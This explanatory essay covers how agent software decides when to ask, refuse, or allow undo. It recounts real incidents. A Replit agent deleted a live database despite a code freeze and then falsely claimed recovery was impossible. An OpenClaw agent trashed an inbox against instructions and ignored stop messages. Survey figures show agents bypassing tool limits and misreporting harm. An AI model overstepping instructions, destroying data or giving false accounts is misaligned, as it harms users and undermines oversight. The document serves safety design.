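The category of tool is too coarse a basis for deciding when an agent should stop and ask, because the same email tool can send a reminder to the user or a contract to a stranger. The software should also consider the recipient and the contents. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which sorts actions into those to execute, ask about or refuse, notes that coding agents typically set their stopping points by category of tool.

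*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends considering whether an action is reversible, how many people it affects, what it costs, whether it is new, and how sure the agent is of the user's intention. These factors are useful signs of how likely harm is and how large it would be. But the guide goes too far by recommending approval for every irreversible action, including every email. A shop that sends 500 routine order confirmations a day can't unsend them, but having to approve each one would make its staff less likely to notice an unusual message.

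### Which quantities are hardest to estimate

It is easy to measure how long a prompt takes, but harder to measure how long someone needs to get back into their work afterward. The other quantities are much less certain.

Harm is rare, so estimating its probability takes a lot of data. If a company found ten harmful transfers among 10,000, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about one in 2,100 and one in 540. In the earlier example, the agent would ask at the lower rate and refuse at the higher one. People may also disagree about what counts as harmful. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The model judged 87 actions safe in one role and only 45 in another.

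The catch rate is even harder to estimate, because the designer needs to know how quickly it falls as the number of prompts grows. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who review code written by agents approved more of it over time and made 28% fewer comments. Habituation could explain this, but so could a heavier workload or justified trust in better code. When Kodathala and colleagues simulated different prompting policies, their ranking changed with the assumed rate of fatigue. A company could measure the decline by planting harmful requests at random points in sessions of different lengths.

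Averages are also a poor guide to very large losses. A one-in-a-million chance of losing €10 million has an expected cost of only €10, yet a small company might not survive the loss. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) therefore compares expected values and also caps the probability of any loss above a chosen size.

Users can sometimes avoid the estimates by setting the thresholds themselves, as LookOut allowed. Someone who can't put a probability on a mistaken transfer may still know they want to be asked about any transfer over €200. Designers can also make mistakes far less harmful by letting users undo them.

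## Deleted databases and inboxes: defaults, undo and irreversible actions

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing. Seven months later, another agent began clearing out a researcher's inbox, although she had told it to wait for her approval. Both instructions were only chat messages, and no software enforced them.

### The Replit database

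Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. SaaStr later published an account of the project. Lemkin had not realized that the app used one database for both testing and live data. The access the agent needed for testing therefore also let it delete live records.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Tom's Hardware quotes one of his instructions as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and no mode in which a user could discuss plans without risking changes. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and Lemkin found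 out only afterwards.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that recovery was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that returned an app, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint. Lemkin recovered the data, but according to SaaStr the agent's answer nearly prevented it. People need to be able to find an undo feature without asking the agent, for example through a "Restore" button beside the deletion in the activity log.

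Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for testing and live use, one-click restoration, a planning-only mode, and access for the agent to Replit's own documentation. Replit now keeps the published app on one database while the editor works on another. This is the most valuable change because an agent that ignores an instruction during testing can no longer reach the live records. The planning-only mode offers weaker protection because, as SaaStr notes, it still doesn't enforce a freeze once the agent is allowed to edit.

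### The inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone. For weeks it sorted a small test inbox without trouble. In February 2026 she gave it access to her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

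Yue attributes what followed to the size of the real inbox. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. Here the summary left out her instruction. The agent later wrote that it remembered the rule and had broken it. But Yue had just restated the rule in her question, so that reply is poor evidence of whether the model still had the rule in its context while it was deleting.

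The screenshots Willison reproduced include a command to trash every email older than February 15 that wasn't on a keep list. Yue told the agent three times in about two minutes to stop, beginning with "Do not do that" and ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands kept running until she reached the computer and shut down the agent's processes.

Fortune (2026) reported that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox, but in a message quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent wrote that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. The Daily Star doesn't report whether Yue restored them, though trashed or archived emails can normally be recovered for a while.

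The commands ran without an enforced approval prompt. OpenClaw can require approval before it runs a command, but an early version of its *Exec approvals* describes running without approval as the default. That version is later than the incident, so it doesn't establish how Yue had set up her agent. An email credential that let the agent read messages but not move them would also have worked, and would have been simpler. The agent needed only read access to make suggestions.

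Soon afterwards, OpenClaw released version 2026.2.24, which added "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" and "do not do that" to the messages that halt a run (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes don't mention Yue, but the phrases match two of her messages. The whole message still has to be a stop phrase, so "stop deleting my emails" presumably wouldn't halt the run. A stop button would be better because users wouldn't have to guess which words work. It should act directly on the software that runs the commands, because a model that has lost one instruction may not follow the next.

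### Why instructions and filters fail

Yue and Lemkin had both stated the right rule, and so had many of the users in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The paper covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. In 56 of them, the model failed to follow an instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 reports, and compaction had removed the instruction from its input in 28, with some overlap. A model that follows instructions more reliably would help with the ignored instructions, but not with the ones that compaction removed.

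Enforced limits also failed, often because they applied to the wrong thing. In 77 reports, a rule covered the agent's built-in file tools but not the commands it ran. An agent that couldn't open a file with its reading tool could print the same file with the command `cat`. In 52 reports, a filter checked the text of a command but not its effect. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, which is also shorthand for the user's home directory, and deleted that directory instead.

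User review played a part in 105 reports, including the 80 with automatic approval and the 31 with uninformative prompts mentioned earlier. Six reports fall into both groups. Clearer prompts could have helped in fewer than a third of the 105, because no prompt appeared in most of the others.

The researchers classified 207 of the reports as confirmed harm or demonstrated attacks. Where the outcome was known, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial work to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse. People mostly post about accidents that upset them, so the typical accident is probably milder. Still, the figures suggest that people often relied on being able to undo actions when they couldn't.

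### Defaults for silence, failure and missing permission

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made fail-safe defaults one of their principles for secure software in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. They reasoned that if somebody forgets to permit something legitimate, a user will be refused and complain, whereas in a system that allows whatever isn't forbidden, a missing rule may go unnoticed for years because everything appears to work.

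Filters on agents' commands illustrate the second kind of error. A designer who blocks deletion with a list of forbidden commands must include `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and every other way to remove a file. A list of permitted commands will also be incomplete, but omitting a command from that list blocks it instead of allowing it.

A missing permission should count as a refusal. OpenClaw applied this rule when it changed how "always allow" works. An approval now covers the exact command in the folder where the user gave it. Approvals from before version 2026.8.1 had no folder attached, so the update deactivated them, and users have to approve those commands again. This is annoying, but the alternative was to guess where each approval should apply.

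Under the current version of *Exec approvals*, OpenClaw denies a command if the prompt times out or cannot reach anyone. Closing the conversation also cancels the pending request, so a late approval cannot restart it. The expiry is useful because the files may have changed since the agent asked. The agent should also report that it received no answer, so that the returning user knows what is unfinished. These safeguards apply only if the user has turned prompts on, and OpenClaw still leaves prompts off by default.

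OpenClaw offers an optional automated reviewer. According to OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, if the reviewer times out or is unavailable, the decision goes to a person, and if no person is reachable, the request is usually denied. On a Mac, OpenClaw also refuses to run commands when it cannot read its list of permissions. Citigroup's order system, by contrast, let the trader continue in 2022 when it could not calculate a basket's value.

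If a prompt appears while someone is typing and "Allow" is preselected, their next press of Enter approves the request. For an irreversible action, Enter should either deny the request or do nothing. An accidental press then delays the work by only a few seconds, because the agent can ask again. For an edit that the user can reverse, preselecting "Allow once" does little damage, but "Always allow" should never be preselected.

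People turn off fail-safe defaults when the refusals annoy them. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The factory workers who disabled a guard for one job also left it disabled. An exception that expired at the end of the task would have let the agent delete the duplicates and then restored the protection.

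### When stopping does the damage

Refusing a step can do more harm than approving it. Suppose an agent is running a database migration, a change to how a database stores information, that splits each customer's full name into two fields. It has converted 60,000 of 100,000 records when it reaches a step that needs approval. Nobody answers, so the software denies the step. Some records are now in the old format and some in the new one, and the website may fail on either. Replit warns its users that such changes can break an app's existing code and need careful planning to avoid downtime or lost data.

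The agent asked too late, but that doesn't justify allowing the step by default. It should ask before it converts the first record, and the approval should cover the whole migration, including what to do if something fails.

Databases can also make stopping safe by grouping several changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent converts the names inside a transaction and loses its connection partway through, the database discards the changes and the website keeps using the old format.

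When a migration is too large for one transaction, the engineer can add the two new fields beside the old one, fill them in gradually, switch the website over, and delete the old field last. The agent could stop after any of these steps and leave a working website. Only the final deletion is hard to reverse, and it can wait days until someone has time to look at it. The same order works for moving files to another disk: copying them, checking the copies, and then deleting the originals.

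A stop button needs the same thought. Shutting down Yue's agent was safe because each email was separate, so the ones it hadn't touched were unaffected. Shutting down an agent halfway through a migration that isn't wrapped in a transaction could do more harm than the agent would have. The button should immediately prevent new steps from starting, and let a running step finish only if interrupting it would leave the data unusable.

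### Four ways to take back an action

Much of what people call undo is postponement. With delayed sending, an email waits in a queue after the user or the agent presses "Send". Gmail, for example, can hold a message for up to 30 seconds. That is long enough for a person who notices a typo at the moment of sending, but too short for an agent that works overnight, whose messages would need to wait until the user can read them in the morning.

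A snapshot is a copy of files or data at one moment that the user can restore later. Restoring it also removes any changes made since. Replit's rollback, for example, discards all later changes, including the user's own edits. If a shop restores its whole database to noon after an accident at three o'clock, it undoes the accident but loses three hours of orders. Restoring only the deleted records avoids this, and taking a new snapshot before any restoration makes the restoration reversible too.

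Trash folders keep deleted items for a fixed period. Replit lets users restore a deleted live database for seven days, after which it is permanently lost. The period has to be longer than people take to notice the deletion, so a week may be too short for records that a company consults once a month.

The fourth method, a trial run, reports what a command would do without doing it. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete. Yue had in effect asked for a trial run, since the agent was supposed to produce suggestions, but nothing prevented it from acting on them. She had also tried the agent on the test inbox for weeks, but that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the problem didn't appear. A trial on a small copy can show that the agent understands the task, but not how it behaves on the full-size original.

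Snapshots and trash folders protect nothing if the agent can delete them. Many developers rely on Git, which records earlier versions of a project, but it stores them in an ordinary folder that an agent can erase. Git also skips files that the developer has set it to ignore, which are often large or contain passwords.

YoloFS, a system from the same team as the 290 reports, addresses both weaknesses. It puts every file change an agent makes in a separate holding area. The agent sees the changed files as if they were real, but the originals stay unchanged until the user accepts the changes, which the agent cannot do itself. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command affected. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the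 task, but they remained in the holding area for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and asked the user fewer questions.

Eleven tasks are too few to give a reliable success rate. Accepting the changes at the end of a session is also an approval, and someone who faces 300 changed files may accept them all after only a glance. But the user at least sees what happened to the files, whereas with a prompt before the command they have to predict it.

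### Actions that nothing reverses

None of these methods can undo the disclosure of information. If an agent sends a customer list to a stranger, deleting the sent message doesn't remove the stranger's copy. The owner of a leaked password can replace it to limit further harm, but the intruder keeps whatever they copied in the meantime. YoloFS therefore asks for approval before an agent reads a sensitive file, but lets it change ordinary files freely.

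Delivered messages are equally final. In another OpenClaw case, reported by Bloomberg News and recounted by The Daily Star, software engineer Chris Boyd gave the agent access to iMessage, and it sent more than 500 unwanted messages to random contacts. Yue's emails were probably recoverable from a folder, but Boyd could only apologize. A limit on the number of recipients would have stopped most of those messages without prompting the user.

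Payments fall in between. A bank may reverse a payment, or the recipient may return it, but Citibank needed two years and an appeals court ruling to establish its right to the Revlon money. A designer should treat a transfer as irreversible if getting the money back depends on someone else's consent.

### Getting an agent to repair the damage

After an accident, an agent could help repair the damage. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied what people want from such repairs. They used a language model to write 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, and plans for repairing the harm in each. People then compared pairs of plans, making 1,130 judgments in total, and rated each plan on eight qualities, such as speed, thoroughness and the risk of causing new harm.

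People generally preferred plans that were quick and focused on the immediate problem, even if they were less thorough or did less to prevent a repeat. This preference favors restoring the deleted records over rolling back the whole app. But two people rating the same pair of plans agreed only slightly more often than chance. Priorities also changed with the setting. For example, good communication mattered more in scenarios about mental health support.

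Li and colleagues used the judgments to train a model that picks the best of several repair plans, and tested it on 50 tasks, such as recovering files and removing malicious programs. In human evaluations, the resulting repairs scored 120 Elo points higher than those of an unaided agent, which means people would prefer them about 67% of the time. They scored only 45 points higher than the repairs of an agent that chose plans using a written list of the eight qualities, a preference rate of about 56%.

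All of this assumes that something else has already detected the harm, and agents often fail to detect it themselves. Among the 207 reports of harm and attacks, where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. Lemkin's agent detected the deletion but was wrong about the remedy. Asking the user to approve a repair plan is therefore one of the better uses of an approval prompt. Such prompts are rare, the user has a strong reason to read them, and people disagree enough about repairs that the agent can't safely assume which one the user wants.

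### Asking first compared with undoing afterwards

Undo reduces the value of a prompt because it reduces the loss that a refusal would avoid. Let *L* be the loss if nobody reverses a harmful action, *R* the cost of reversing it, and *q* the chance that someone notices in time and can do so. The expected loss from a harmful action is then

*qR* + (1 − *q*)*L*.

This replaces *L* in the earlier rule for when a prompt is worth its cost. For example, a deletion might cost €2,000 if permanent but €5 to reverse. As in the earlier transfer example, one request in 1,000 is harmful, the user catches half of those, and answering takes 30 seconds, worth €0.50. The figures are invented and leave out false refusals.

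| Undo available | Expected loss from a harmful deletion | Saving per prompt | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €2,000 | €1.00 | €0.50 |
| Yes, and someone notices in time 50% of the time | €1,002.50 | €0.50 | €0.50 |
| Yes, and someone notices in time 90% of the time | €204.50 | €0.10 | €0.50 |

Without an undo, the prompt's benefit is twice its burden. If people can undo a deletion and do so in time nine times out of ten, the burden is five times the benefit. The result depends heavily on whether people notice the deletion in time, so a clear summary of what the agent deleted may help more than a better prompt beforehand.

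In the 290-report analysis, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known, later in 10%, and not at all in 8%. The true share of unnoticed harm is surely higher, because people rarely report what they haven't noticed. Deleted code can be especially easy to miss, because deleting the code that causes an error message may also remove the message.

### Which actions still need a prompt

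| Action | Treatment when undo is available |
|---|---|
| Editing a project file or moving one to the trash | Run it and keep the earlier version |
| Sending a routine message to a known contact | Run it after a delay |
| Paying a new recipient, publishing something, or sending files to an outsider | Ask |
| Emptying the trash, deleting backups or turning off snapshots | Ask, or block it if the agent never needs to do it |
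| Reading passwords or other secrets | Block it unless the task requires it, and then ask |
| Changing live data while testing | Give the agent no access |

Requests to delete backups or other ways to undo actions are easy to overlook because they can look like routine cleanup. An agent told to free up disk space, for example, might naturally choose to delete a backup. Once the backup is gone, every later deletion is permanent, including those the software allowed without a prompt because a backup existed.

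The size of a change can also justify a prompt. One trashed email is easy to restore, but a user whose agent has trashed or archived hundreds has to pick out the important ones, and may miss a few before the trash empties automatically. A single prompt that gives the total would be enough. When a user has explicitly asked to approve something first, as Yue did, the software should enforce that request as a rule, even for actions it would normally allow without asking.
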